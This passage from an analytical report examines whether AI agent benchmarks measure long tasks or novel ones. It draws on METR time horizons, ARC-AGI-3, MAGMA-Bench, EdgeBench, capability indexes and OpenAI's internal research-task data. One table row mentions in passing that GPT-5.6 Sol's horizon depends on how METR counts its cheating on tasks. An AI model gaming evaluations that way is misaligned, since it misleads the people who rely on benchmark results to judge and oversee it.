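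The difference came from a misleading name in the original instructions, not from memory. The instructions called the document the "AR report", but its actual name was "ARA report". The agent often searched for the exact phrase, found nothing and guessed. Without the misleading name, it searched more broadly and found the report more often. Anyone who saw only the two success rates could easily have drawn the wrong conclusion. Even if an agent does equally well on an altered copy, that shows only that it doesn't depend on the original wording, and it may still have memorized the method.

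Finally, researchers can train a model themselves and leave a whole domain out of the training data. This gives them the most control, since they know exactly what data they used. But they usually start from an existing model and can't inspect the data its developer trained it on. The domain they leave out may also be harder or easier than the others for reasons unrelated to novelty.

### Robot missions of five lengths

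*MAGMA-Bench* (Bernat, Grard and colleagues, 2026) varies both the length and the novelty of its tasks. A model directs one to three simulated robots in 12 kinds of setting, such as warehouse sorting, laundry and coffee making. It chooses each robot's next skill, such as take, put or press, and other software works out the movements. The model therefore doesn't need to interpret camera images or control a robot's arm, which removes a common source of failures unrelated to length or novelty.

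A mission's length is the number of successful skills in an expert's solution, from 10 to 90. This count doesn't depend on how familiar a human is with the task. Novelty is relative to a training set of 261,646 examples that the researchers released with the benchmark. The missions are new instances of the kinds of task in the training set, new combinations of familiar elements, or packaging tasks, which the training set leaves out.

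The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on these examples and tested it on 1,254 runs of 99 missions, many with disruptions such as failed grasps or changed instructions.

| Skills needed | Success before training | Success after training |
|---|---|---|
| 10–15 | 2.4% | 72.7% |
| 16–30 | 1.7% | 39.3% |
| 31–45 | 1.6% | 32.4% |
| 46–65 | 0% | 30.0% |
| 66–90 | 0% | 21.9% |

After training, the model succeeded in 38.2% of runs on familiar kinds of mission (95% interval 35.1–41.4%), 33.3% on new combinations (27.1–40.2%) and 24.0% on packaging (17.9–31.4%). The intervals for familiar missions and new combinations overlap, so the evidence of a difference between them is weak, but the packaging result is more clearly lower.

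In their main results, Bernat and colleagues report success by length and by novelty, but not for each combination of the two. This matters because the packaging missions are longer than average, with four of the ten in the longest band, compared with 24 of the other 89. If success depended only on length, packaging would have a success rate of about 33%, based on the rates in the table. Length can therefore explain some of the gap between 38% and 24%, but around nine points remain.

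The effect of novelty may be larger than nine points, because packaging involves only one robot. Without disruptions, the trained model succeeded on 67.6% of single-robot missions and 11.4% of multi-robot ones, so packaging should have been easier than average. But with only one held-out setting, the effect of its novelty can't be separated from the effects of its other peculiarities. Packaging is also only partly novel, since it uses the same system of skills as the training tasks.

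The longest missions may have been partly novel to the model because of their length. The program that generated the training examples added requests to a mission until the mission needed more than 40 decisions. Missions of 66 to 90 skills are probably longer than most of those examples, so the model had little practice with them. This could explain some of the decline on the longest missions, but not the sharp drop between the two shortest bands.

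The researchers also tested GPT-6.1 Sol and Google's Gemini Robotics ER 2 on a subset of 215 runs. Gemini's success fell as missions got longer, while GPT's rose and fell without a steady trend. The novelty categories mean little for these two models, because outsiders don't know whether their training included packaging robots. The best evidence that length itself makes missions harder comes from comparing the shortest and longest missions within the same setting. Across four models, the average share of goals completed was between 1.5 and 30.1 percentage points lower on the longest missions, depending on the model.

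### Training on long tasks and testing elsewhere

Mehta and colleagues studied the problem through training. Practice on long tasks should also help agents in other domains if it teaches general skills, such as keeping to a goal and checking one's work, but not if it teaches only the quirks of those tasks.

The researchers trained an open model, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, on 363 tasks involving documents, spreadsheets, calendars, files and websites, but not software engineering. Successful runs typically took 30 to 40 rounds of tool use. The model first learned from 3,000 good runs by another model, Kimi K2.6, and then practised the same tasks with rewards for the share of requirements it met. The researchers tested it on 40 similar tasks kept out of training and on five outside benchmarks.

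| Test | Type of work | Before | After | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 tasks kept aside | Same as in training | 10.0% | 27.5% | 17.5 |
| Toolathlon | Long tasks with many tools | 22.2% | 31.8% | 9.6 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Changes to large codebases | 20.5% | 26.3% | 5.8 |
| τ²-Bench | Conversations with customers | 54.8% | 60.1% | 5.3 |
| BFCL-V4 | Calls to software functions | 55.7% | 59.2% | 3.5 |
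| Terminal-Bench 2 | Difficult command-line work | 44.9% | 47.7% | 2.8 |

The gain on tasks from the same collection was nearly twice the largest gain on any outside test. That outside gain was on Toolathlon, the least independent of the outside tests. The training tasks were inspired by Toolathlon and reused some of its tools, and the researchers considered Toolathlon scores when choosing their models.

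The gains in software engineering are the most interesting because the training tasks left out that domain. On SWE-Bench Pro, the trained model formally tested its work in 73.3% of runs, up from 37.5% for the original model. The share of retrieved information that it had already looked up fell from 22.5% to 14.3%. These habits should be useful in any long task. Mehta and colleagues also describe a task about website statistics in which the original model calculated conversion rates above 100% because it divided clicks by store views. The trained model considered the order of the recorded events and divided store views by clicks.

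But a domain missing from this training may still be familiar to the model. It had scored 44.9% on Terminal-Bench 2 beforehand, so it could already do many command-line tasks. The results are better evidence that working habits carry over between familiar domains than that training on long tasks prepares a model for unfamiliar ones.

The study also can't show that the length of the training tasks caused the gains. That would require training a second copy of the model on short tasks with the same tools. The researchers did only one full training run and give no confidence intervals, so the smaller gains could be partly due to chance. The training also rewarded the model for using several tools and finishing normally, even when it met few of the requirements, so some of the improvement may come from the model attempting tasks more often. On Toolathlon's office tasks, for example, success in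 an earlier evaluation rose from 0% to 16.5%.

### Learning during a long task

An unfamiliar task can become familiar. A new employee may need a week to understand a company's software but can then change it in an hour. If an agent has enough time and feedback, its progress shows whether it can do the same.

*EdgeBench* (2026), by ByteDance's Seed research group, gives agents at least 12 hours of running time on each of 134 tasks, including scientific modelling, changes to large codebases, mathematical proofs and games. Human experts would need an estimated 57.2 hours per task on average, and up to 320 hours. Agents can test their work with local tools any number of times, and can also submit it to a separate judge that scores it on hidden cases.

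ByteDance ran five models three times on each task. Progress on individual tasks was irregular, with long plateaus and sudden jumps. Averaged over all tasks, however, each model's best score so far closely followed the curve

S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid/t)^β)

Here t is the time the agent has worked, S_max is the score the curve approaches in the long run, t_mid is when the agent reaches half of S_max, and β sets how steeply the score rises. For example, with t_mid at two hours and β at 1, an agent would reach two thirds of S_max after four hours and 86% after 12 hours. The curve explained at least 99.7% of the variation in each model's average score over time. When ByteDance fitted the curve to only the first 6.5 hours, the curve also predicted the rest of the 12 hours well.

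The best score so far can never go down, so a curve of this kind would rise even if the agent made a series of unrelated guesses. To test whether agents were learning, ByteDance compared continuous runs with independent restarts. Continuous runs did better, which is good evidence that agents benefited from what they had done earlier in the run.

The agents' learning speed is harder to interpret. ByteDance reports that it has roughly doubled every three months in models released since September 2025. But an agent that already knows the right method will also reach half its maximum score quickly, without learning much. Newer models may learn faster, know more at the start, or both. Chollet's measure of skill-acquisition efficiency would correct for the knowledge they start with, but nobody has a way to measure it for these models. All the tasks are also long, so the benchmark can't show whether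 the same agents would have found short unfamiliar tasks easier.

Doing well on a long research task doesn't always require new ideas, either. In *Beyond Final Scores*, Li and colleagues also used language models to judge whether the agents' best solutions to the research and engineering tasks contained new methods. They counted only three of the 252 solutions as novel. The strongest solutions mostly adapted or combined established techniques. A high score on these tasks is therefore poor evidence that an agent could invent a method.

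The *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) tests whether experience from one assignment helps with the next. More than 50 professionals wrote 120 tasks with five levels each, and an agent must pass each level to reach the next. In one task, a team that uses an old version of an open-source processor design asks the agent which later fixes affect its chips. The agent must then diagnose a faulty counter, adapt the fixes to the old design, check its security and write a list of faults for customers. Later levels draw on findings from earlier ones.

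The agents' underlying models don't change during the exam, but agents can save notes and procedures and reuse them in later levels and tasks. Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code did best of the 17 combinations of model and harness, passing 47.7% of the levels and completing all five levels in 23.3% of the tasks. For these results, agents that failed a level received feedback and could try once more. This raised the share of levels passed by a median of 5.3 percentage points over a single attempt without feedback. The gain can't be attributed to learning from feedback alone, because agents also got a second attempt.

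A level has about 27 requirements on average, and the agent must meet all of them to pass. If it had a 97% chance of meeting each one independently, it would pass a level with 27 requirements only 44% of the time. Levels that the agent never reaches also count as failures, so a mistake at the first level means it fails all five.

These rules make the headline score hard to read as a measure of learning. Suppose that an agent passes every level it reaches with probability p. The share of all levels it passes is then

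(p + p² + p³ + p⁴ + p⁵) / 5

With p at 0.76, this comes to 47%, and the agent completes all five levels in 25% of the tasks. Both figures are close to Opus 5's actual results, so its overall score is about what a constant chance of passing each level would produce. Opus 5 may still have learned a lot, because the later levels may be harder and experience may have offset the added difficulty.

Evaluators can start an agent at any level of the exam by giving it the files it would otherwise have produced itself. They could compare an agent that reaches level four through the earlier levels with one that starts there. Both would have the same assignment, so the difference in success would show how much the experience of the earlier levels helped. The main results come only from runs that start at level one.

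Experience from other tasks doesn't always help a model. When Li and colleagues provided it, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's average score rose by 0.093 on a scale from 0 to 1, but Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell by 0.017. Notes from an earlier task can mislead an agent if they contain a wrong conclusion or a method that doesn't suit the new task.

### Reading a two-by-two comparison

The most direct test would give the same agent short and long tasks, with familiar and novel versions of each. The conclusion would still depend on how one compares the scores. Here are some invented results, with the odds of success in brackets.

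| | Familiar | Novel |
|---|---|---|
| **Short** | 90% (9 to 1) | 60% (1.5 to 1) |
| **Long** | 60% (1.5 to 1) | 20% (0.25 to 1) |

Novelty lowers this agent's score by 30 percentage points on short tasks and 40 on long ones. Length also lowers it by 30 points on familiar tasks and 40 on novel ones. Measured in percentage points, length and novelty each seem to lower the score more when the other is present.

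In terms of odds, they don't. Novelty divides the odds by six on short tasks, from 9 to 1.5, and again by six on long tasks, from 1.5 to 0.25. On the scale of log-odds, where dividing by six means subtracting ln 6, or about 1.79, the two difficulties simply add up:

ln 9 − 1.79 − 1.79 = ln 0.25

If the agent had scored 30% on long novel tasks, the conclusions would be different. The losses from length and novelty would add up exactly in percentage points, but novelty would divide the odds of success on long tasks by only 3.5. On the log-odds scale, each difficulty would then seem to reduce the other's effect.

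The right scale depends on the purpose. A company that wants to know how many jobs will fail should use percentage points, since moving 100 long jobs from familiar to novel work causes 40 extra failures. Researchers who want to know whether long novel tasks involve a special difficulty could use log-odds, as METR's time-horizon curve does. On that scale, a score of 20% is not evidence of such a difficulty. Reporting all four scores is best because readers can then make either comparison.

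Such a test would also need many tasks. With 50 in each cell, the extra 10-point loss on long novel tasks would have a 95% interval of about plus or minus 24 points, so it could easily be due to chance. For the interval to just exclude zero, each cell would need about 280 tasks, which is more than the 228 in METR's entire Time Horizon 1.1 suite.

### Where the main benchmarks stand

The table rates the main benchmarks on length and novelty. The novelty ratings are rough because novelty depends on what developers have trained their models on. MAGMA-Bench comes closest to a full two-by-two test, but only for models trained on its own examples.

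| Benchmark | Length | Novelty for current models | What it varies |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | About 5 minutes per puzzle for a human | Fairly low: new puzzles in a familiar format | The rule to infer |
| ARC-AGI-3 | A few minutes per game for a human | High at its launch, less certain now | The game and its levels |
| SWE-bench Verified | Minutes to several hours for a human | Low: public problems and solutions | The software problem |
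| METR's Time Horizon 1.1 | Seconds to more than eight hours for a human | Mostly low, probably higher on long tasks | Human time |
| EBR-bench | 2 to 4 hours per playthrough for a human | Fairly high: an obscure game with a rulebook | Amount of practice |
| MAGMA-Bench | 10 to 90 skills | Three degrees, relative to its training set | Step count and novelty |
| EdgeBench | 57 hours on average for a human expert | Mixed: known fields, but unfamiliar details | Running time |
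| Continual Learning Exam | Five linked work assignments | Mixed, and lower as experience builds up | Experience and feedback |

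## How the same models score on both kinds of test

No benchmark yet tests the leading commercial models on short and long tasks in both familiar and novel versions. The next best evidence comes from models that have been tested on both METR's tasks and the ARC Prize Foundation's games. If both scores measure the same ability, a model that scores higher than others on one test should usually do so on the other.

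### The paired scores

Few models have taken both kinds of test, partly because METR has limited capacity, so it measures some models long after their release and skips others. The table shows three models that have both a time horizon and an ARC-AGI-3 score. It also includes Claude Opus 4.5, whose ARC score comes from the older ARC-AGI-2 puzzles.

| Model | 50% time horizon | Score on novel tasks |
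|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (late 2025) | About 5 hours (Time Horizon 1.1) | 37.6% on ARC-AGI-2 (late 2025) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | About 12 hours, interval 5–66 (Time Horizon 1.1) | 0.50% on ARC-AGI-3 (April scoring) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (summer 2026) | 11.3 to over 270 hours, depending on how METR counts cheating (June) | 7.78% on ARC-AGI-3 (9 July, standard harness) |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | About a working week (TH2, from press accounts in November) | 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard harness, 99.9% with the adapted one (2 September) |

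GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 5 also have scores on the games, but neither METR's summer chart nor the press accounts of its new suite give time horizons for these models.

The contrast is sharpest for Opus 4.6. It had an even chance of completing software tasks that take a person a day and a half of work, but it scored only 0.50% on games that most successful human players finish in minutes. Slow play doesn't explain the low score, because even the slowest completed level earns 4%. Opus 4.6 can therefore have completed at most an eighth of the levels, with later levels weighted more heavily. The standard harness probably lowered its score, but OpenAI's changes to the harness only tripled Sol's score on the public games, and the same gain would bring Opus 4.6 to 1.5%.

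Opus 4.6 had a long time horizon but did not learn unfamiliar games efficiently. This one case shows that an agent able to do a day's programming can't necessarily pick up every small task that a person can, but it doesn't show that the two abilities are unrelated. Compared with other models of the time, Opus 4.6 did well on both kinds of test. It was the best available model on the games when they launched, and its time horizon was above METR's earlier trend, as Timothy Lee pointed out. But its lead on the games was a fraction of a percentage point, too small to draw conclusions from.

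By September both numbers had risen a great deal, and there are several possible explanations. Models may have become better at reasoning in general, which would help with both a debugging job and an unfamiliar game. They may have become better at keeping notes and summaries, which long tasks need and which made a large difference to Astra's score on the games. Or developers may have trained for each kind of test separately, using software tasks for one and imitations of the public games for the other. *ARC-AGI-3* leans towards this last explanation. It argues that models still depend on task-specific training, now on chains of reasoning instead of answers, and that they will therefore become capable in new areas where companies invest in data and automatic checks.

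Astra's results can't settle the question because too much about the model changed at once. OpenAI credits it to years of research on pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment. A developer could find out more by training two copies of a model, one with game-like tasks and one without, and testing both copies on the games and on long software tasks.

### Why a plain correlation misleads

The correlation between the two scores would almost certainly be high, but it would mean little, because newer models are better at nearly everything. Similarly, children's shoe sizes correlate with their reading ability because both increase with age.

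Here is an invented example with two models released at each of three dates.

| Release | Model | Time horizon | Score on games |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | A | 2 hours | 10% |
| January | B | 4 hours | 5% |
| May | C | 8 hours | 40% |
| May | D | 16 hours | 30% |
| September | E | 32 hours | 80% |
| September | F | 64 hours | 70% |

The correlation between the games score and the logarithm of the horizon is 0.90. Yet at every date, the model with the longer horizon did worse on the games. The correlation would therefore mislead someone choosing between E and F, or a developer who hoped to improve one score by working on the other.

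The two measures can be compared by checking whether models that are ahead of their date on one are also ahead on the other. One way is to draw a trend line for each measure and see how far each model lies above or below it, but the answer depends on the shape of the line. A simpler way is to pair models released at about the same time and check whether the one with the longer horizon also scores higher on the games. If there were no relationship, the model with the longer horizon would score higher in all of five separate pairs only once in 32 times, so even a modest number of pairs could be informative.

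The real data don't allow this yet. Opus 4.6, Sol and Astra came out months apart, so release date alone could explain their order. Even if the two rankings were unrelated, there would be a one in six chance of three models falling in the same order on both. The order also isn't certain, because the low end of the range for Sol's horizon is below the estimate for Opus 4.6.

The timing of the tests also made the comparison harder. In spring 2026, all the leading models scored about 0.5% or less on the games. By October and November, the listed scores were between 96% and 100%. The games could separate the leading models well only for a few months in between, when METR's older suite could no longer measure their horizons reliably. Scores for the autumn models with the standard harness would help, since Astra's 62.7% leaves plenty of room for higher scores.

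Errors in the human times are a smaller problem for this comparison than the small number of long tasks. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that a systematic error in those times as large as the usual difference between people would change horizons by a factor of 2.3. Such an error would change all the models' horizons together, so it would hardly affect which model comes first. Taking account of failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. If that is the spread across models, the ratio between any two models' horizons changes by at most 15%.

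### The case for one underlying ability

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, from vocabulary to reaction time. Psychologists use factor analysis to look for a few hidden quantities that could produce these correlations, and they call the largest one general intelligence, or g. Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, notes that AI models' benchmark scores are also all positively correlated, so a single number can summarise them fairly well.

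The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is such a number. Epoch AI calculates it from about 50 benchmarks and 200 models, most of which have results on only a minority of the benchmarks. It assumes that model m's score on benchmark b is

score = σ(α(C − D))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α sets how sharply the benchmark separates weaker from stronger models, and σ is the S-shaped logistic function that METR also uses. When α is 1, a model two units above a benchmark's difficulty scores 88%, and a model one unit below it scores 27%. Epoch fits C, D and α to all the known scores together, so it can compare two models even if they have no benchmark in common.

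ECI scores also correlate with time horizons. *The Real World vs the Graphs*, a post on the writer Ramez Naam's site, gives the rule of thumb that among the models METR had measured, the 80% time horizon doubled with every five-point increase in ECI. Aigazine, a small news site, reports that Epoch's ECI-based estimates matched METR's time horizons with an R² of 0.92.

A single ability could even produce the contrast in Opus 4.6's scores. Suppose that 12-hour software tasks have a difficulty of 0 and an α of 1, while the games have a difficulty of 1.8 and an α of 3. A model with a capability of 0 then scores 50% on the software tasks and about 0.5% on the games. A model with a capability of 2 scores 88% and 65%. These numbers are made up, but they resemble what happened between February and September, and only the model's capability changes. The games look easier than a 12-hour task only because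 people find them easy, but a test that is short for people can still be among the hardest for a model.

The same reasoning applies to Astra's lead over Sol. Jaeho Lee of Epoch AI reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra has an ECI of 166 and Sol 162. By the rule of thumb, that four-point lead should mean an 80% time horizon about 1.7 times as long, but Astra scored eight times as high as Sol on the games with the standard harness. If one ability explains both gaps, game scores must rise very steeply with ability in this range. Otherwise, Astra has an advantage on the games that the ECI hardly measures, such as better note-taking or practice on similar games.

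But the R² of 0.92 has the same weakness as the correlation in the invented table. The models METR tested span several years, and both the ECI and the time horizon rose throughout. The rule of thumb may therefore reflect two trends that rose together, and be little help in comparing models released in the same month.

It also means that a horizon calculated from a capability index can't be evidence for a single general ability. For example, *The Real World vs the Graphs* cites an estimate by Benjamin Todd, the founder of 80,000 Hours, that the best available models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. This is close to the working week reported for Astra, but Todd derived it from Anthropic's internal capability index. The estimate therefore assumes that general capability predicts task length, which is the claim in question.

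### Uneven profiles

If models differed in only one ability, the stronger of two models would do better on every test, apart from chance. The most useful evidence against this idea therefore comes from pairs of models of the same generation where one does better on one kind of test and the other does better on the other kind. Aigazine's report includes three models from late 2025 that METR has also measured.

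| Model | Horizon estimated from the ECI | Horizon measured by METR |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 4.9 hours | About 3.7 hours |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.5 hours | About 6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.6 hours | About 5 hours |

Of the three models, Gemini had the longest estimated horizon but the shortest measured one. With so few models and such wide intervals, this could be chance, but an earlier Gemini model had shown the same pattern. In 2025 a forum user remarked in *tdko's shortform* that METR had measured a horizon of only 39 minutes for Gemini 2.5 Pro, against about 90 for o3 and 80 for Claude Opus 4. The user had expected better from such a good model, though Gemini 2.5 Pro had never done especially well on SWE-bench either. A likely explanation is that Google's models of that period were weaker at agentic software work than at other things, and METR's suite consists mostly of such work.

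Epoch AI found a more general version of this in 2025, when it looked for more than one underlying factor in benchmark scores. The first factor was general capability. The second separated models that were good at agentic tasks but weaker at vision and mathematics from models with the opposite strengths. Epoch nicknamed it "Claudiness" because Claude models stood out on it. Statistically, it is a second ability, but it doesn't separate skill at long tasks from skill at novel ones. A model could score high on it because it is good at using tools, whether the task takes ten minutes or ten hours.

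Models' scores were still uneven across subjects in the autumn of 2026. Jaeho Lee also reports separate indexes for mathematics and software engineering. Astra scored a record 170 in mathematics. In software engineering it scored 164, behind Claude Fable 5.1's 167, although Fable's overall ECI was two points lower than Astra's. If software skill matters most for METR's tasks, Fable 5.1 could have the longer time horizon. Measuring its horizon would be a good test of whether the overall index or the software index predicts time horizons better.

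Zhou and colleagues proposed a finer division in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025). They rated test questions on 18 demands, including several kinds of reasoning and knowledge, and estimated how much of each demand a model could handle. Two of the demands, how much work a question involves and how unusual it is, resemble length and novelty. Their method therefore gives a model separate results for each, even when a single question contains both. They applied it to models answering questions, not to agents working through tasks, so it doesn't show how the two would separate in METR's suite or in the games.

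None of this rules out a general ability. A person can be good at most mental tests and still be much better with words than with shapes, and models may likewise have a large general factor and smaller specific ones. The general factor's apparent size also depends on which tests are used. Lewis points out that when Epoch adds many hard coding benchmarks to an index, a model that is especially good at coding rises in it, partly because coding now makes up more of what the index calls "general capability". A model's scores can diverge even between tests of novelty, as Inkling 2 Small's did between the ARC puzzles and games.

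### Scales without equal intervals

Lewis's main argument is about a different problem, which would remain even if there were only one ability. He argues that no measure of AI capability has a scale on which each step means the same amount, as a degree does on a thermometer, so none can show how much better one model is than another. If one person gets 6 out of 10 on a maths test and another gets 4, the first is probably better at maths, but not 50% better.

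The time horizon may not avoid this problem, even though an hour is a fixed length of time. Lewis gives Opus 4.5 a horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 one of 719. He shows that if hours are treated as units of capability, this 426-minute increase is larger than all the progress in AI up to and including Opus 4.5. Counted in doublings, the same increase is 1.3, compared with about 13 between GPT-2's two seconds and Opus 4.5. Both descriptions use the same data, so we can't tell from the data which is right.

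He suspects the exponential growth comes largely from how people work. The time a person needs for a task grows exponentially with its difficulty, so a model that improves steadily would complete tasks of exponentially growing length. In support, he notes that the horizon doubles with roughly every six percentage points a model gains on METR's suite. He allows that one could instead take time as the real measure of ability and conclude that models are improving exponentially, but one would then have to say the same of a child who goes from times tables to a doctorate in mathematics.

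The ECI's units also depend on the assumption that a logistic curve relates capability to score. The curve determines how large a gain in capability each gain in score represents, and other curves fit about as well. In a comparison Lewis cites from the paper behind the index, the logistic curve had an R² of 0.8641 and a straight line cut off at both ends had 0.8683. The choice of curve matters most for very low and very high scores. Opus 4.7 scored 0.18% on the games and GPT-5.5 scored 0.43%. That gap is a quarter of a percentage point on a linear scale, but on a logistic scale it is as large as the gap between 50% and 70%.

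This means nobody can say whether Astra improved more at long tasks or at novel ones. A rise from 12 hours to a working week and a rise from 0.50% to 62.7% have no common unit. Models can still be ranked, because a ranking holds on any scale that keeps the better model ahead. This is another reason to compare the rankings of models from the same period. The measured quantities are also still useful, since a user who wants to know whether an agent can handle a 12-hour job doesn't need a scale with equal units of capability.

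Lewis also questions whether a well-known agreement between the measures, that progress sped up around 2024, is independent evidence of a real acceleration. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post on METR's January 2026 update, reports that horizons had grown about threefold a year before 2024 and were now growing about tenfold. The ECI also began to rise faster in 2024. Reasoning models arrived that year, which could explain a real acceleration, but so did many new benchmarks in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning. On Lewis's analysis, these separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as older benchmarks do. METR's suite has a similar change where the one-step tasks end and the longer ones begin. On both measures, models improving at a constant rate could seem to speed up as they moved on to the sharper tests.

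He calls his evidence far from conclusive. Even if the benchmarks became sharper, the acceleration could still be real and the ECI could be measuring it correctly. The arrival of reasoning models is a separate reason to expect an acceleration. But if both measures switched to reasoning-heavy tasks at about the same time, their agreement is weaker evidence of a real acceleration than agreement between two unrelated measures would be.

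## How agents do on real work

Much of the work that companies want to give agents is both long and partly new, so it is useful for comparing how well tests of long tasks and tests of novel tasks predict agents' performance. The best evidence comes from organisations that gave agents work like their own and judged the results. Nearly all of these organisations work on AI, so the evidence covers research and software far better than fields such as law or nursing.

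### Research tasks at OpenAI

On 18 November 2026, OpenAI published estimates of how often its agents complete research tasks for its staff without help.

| Human time needed | Unaided success in March | Unaided success in October |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The tasks come from real projects, and nobody chose them for being easy to score. They are presumably also partly new to the models, since they involve code and systems that exist only inside the company. (OpenAI could train its models on its own code, which would make the tasks less new.)

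Success is harder to establish here than on a benchmark, because most of these tasks have no scoring program. For similar figures in September, OpenAI used what it calls an agentic classifier, presumably an AI agent that searches a task's records for evidence of how it ended. The task lengths were also estimates. OpenAI left out tasks with an uncertain outcome, which can skew the success rate. If agents clearly succeed at 40 tasks and clearly fail at 40, and another 20 are uncertain, the reported rate is 50%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 60%. Research whose value becomes clear only months later is especially likely to be left out, so the estimates may mostly describe work that is easier to check.

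The success rate also depends on what counts as help. In the September data, people had intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. If that was still true in October, agents would have completed more than 70% of such tasks with or without help, twice as many as they completed alone. But the two reports may count interventions differently. A researcher may also step in only to add a preference, and the task then no longer counts as unaided, even though the agent would have managed anyway.

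Success varied more between kinds of work than between task lengths. The table combines OpenAI's figures with two reported in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT. Inference here means running a trained model to answer users' requests.

| Kind of task | Unaided success |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
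| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code for inference and serving | 25% |

TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives rates for some broader categories between August and October: 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

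Task length could explain some of these differences, since answering a technical question usually takes a person less time than writing code for a serving system, but the kind of work probably matters in itself. In October, success was only 11 percentage points lower on the longer band of tasks than on the shorter one. At that rate, on METR's kind of curve, the inference tasks would have to be about 40 times as long as the monitoring tasks for length alone to explain the gap between 79% and 25%. That is possible, because checking a training run might take ten minutes and changing a serving system most of a day.

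### Why the trend is hard to read

Researchers choose which tasks to give agents, and their choices changed during the year. OpenAI warned that this may explain part of the improvement, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad* (2026).

A shift in the mix of tasks can greatly change the overall success rate, even if agents don't improve. For example, if agents always complete 70% of one kind of task and 10% of another, their overall success rate rises from 23% to 46% when the easier kind grows from 22% to 60% of the tasks they receive. OpenAI reported the same increase for its shorter tasks.

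The mix of tasks seems to have shifted toward those that agents do best. In January, OpenAI's researchers used agents mainly to write research and infrastructure code. By August, they were using them notably more for technical help and monitoring runs, the two kinds of task with the highest success rates in the table. But OpenAI also found that researchers were delegating more high-level and longer work. Sorting tasks by length only partly corrects for this, because a three-hour task from October may be harder than one from March. If so, the agents improved more than the success rates suggest. OpenAI could check this by giving its current agents a sample of the tasks from March.

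The low success rates also don't mean that the agents are of little use. In an internal poll, 27 of 28 researchers said they would rather have the company's latest internal model than a mid-career human engineer plus a model from 2024, Infobae reports. More than two thirds of researchers were running at least four agents at once by mid-October. Someone working this way can discard a failed attempt and keep a good one, as long as the two are easy to tell apart. (The people polled work for a company that sells these agents, so they may not be typical users.)

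### What the two measures would have predicted

Press accounts put Astra's 50% time horizon at about a working week. With a horizon of 40 hours and the slope of Claude Opus 4.5's curve, METR's formula gives an 82% chance of success on a three-hour task and 75% on a six-hour task. OpenAI's agents had success rates of 46% and 35% on tasks of about these lengths. A METR-style curve through those two results would put the 50% horizon on OpenAI's own work at a little over two hours, less than a fifteenth of the horizon on METR's tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses the same data to argue that popular forecasts are far too high.

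Part of the gap could come from how the two organisations measure task length. METR's times are closer to a newcomer's, so if OpenAI's estimates assume a researcher who knows the company's systems, OpenAI would count the same job as shorter. On small fixes to METR's code, newcomers took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers, and a difference of that size on OpenAI's tasks could explain most of the gap. However, METR's few timings of longer fixes suggest that learning the code adds about an hour whatever the size of the job. A task that takes an insider three hours would then take a newcomer four, and the formula's prediction would fall only from 82% to 79%.

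The novelty scores are even less useful for predicting how often an agent will succeed at real work. By October, the leading models scored close to 100% on ARC-AGI-3, so a model that fails at half of its real tasks could get about the same score as one that fails at a tenth of them.

The time horizon does better at predicting how fast agents improved. Between Claude Opus 4.6 in February and Astra in September, the best reported horizon rose from about 12 hours to 40. If the slope is the same as before, this should double the odds of success on a task of any given length. At OpenAI, the odds rose by a factor of 2.9 on the shorter tasks and 3.6 on the longer ones, while the best score on the games with the standard harness rose from 0.50% to 62.7%. The comparison is crude, because Opus 4.6 is not an OpenAI model and the mix of tasks changed. Still, the time horizon would have given a much closer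 estimate of progress at work than the games.

### Work that experts judged

Epoch AI's work test of November 2026 is a check on the ECI, its index of general capability. Epoch gave six models tasks from its own work and compared the results with the standard it sets for employees. None met that standard, including the two that lead the ECI, so leading the index was not enough to do the job acceptably. The result doesn't rule out using the index to choose between models, because it doesn't show which came closest to the standard. The standard is also one employer's, and a new employee might not meet it on the first day.

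In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents using Claude Opus 4.8 research questions from two unpublished pieces of work. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the original authors rejected both results. A further run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions turned out similarly.

Because the research was unpublished, the agents could hardly have remembered the answers, and the authors understood the questions better than any outside judge. But researchers who have already answered a question may be too quick to reject a different approach to it. Two cases are also too few to show much about how often agents fail, since an agent that succeeded half the time would still fail both one time in four. The study is more informative about where the agents failed. They could build and run the experiments but did not produce a result the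 authors would accept.

In METR's judgment tasks, published on 20 November 2026, models designed evaluations and scored philosophical arguments. METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful, and the models scored the arguments worse than people did. Newsroom America reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 are now "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, where models were "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Models therefore improved without producing a design good enough to use, so the bar must be lower than actual usefulness.

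How much this result shows depends on the number of designs and how often people produce a useful one. If METR's staff would find only one in five human designs useful, an equally good model would produce no useful design in ten attempts about 11% of the time. Judges from a single organisation may also share preferences about what makes a good evaluation. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed the more creative tasks and wasn't surprised that models fall short on them. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such work to remain hard to establish.

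### Passing the tests and passing review

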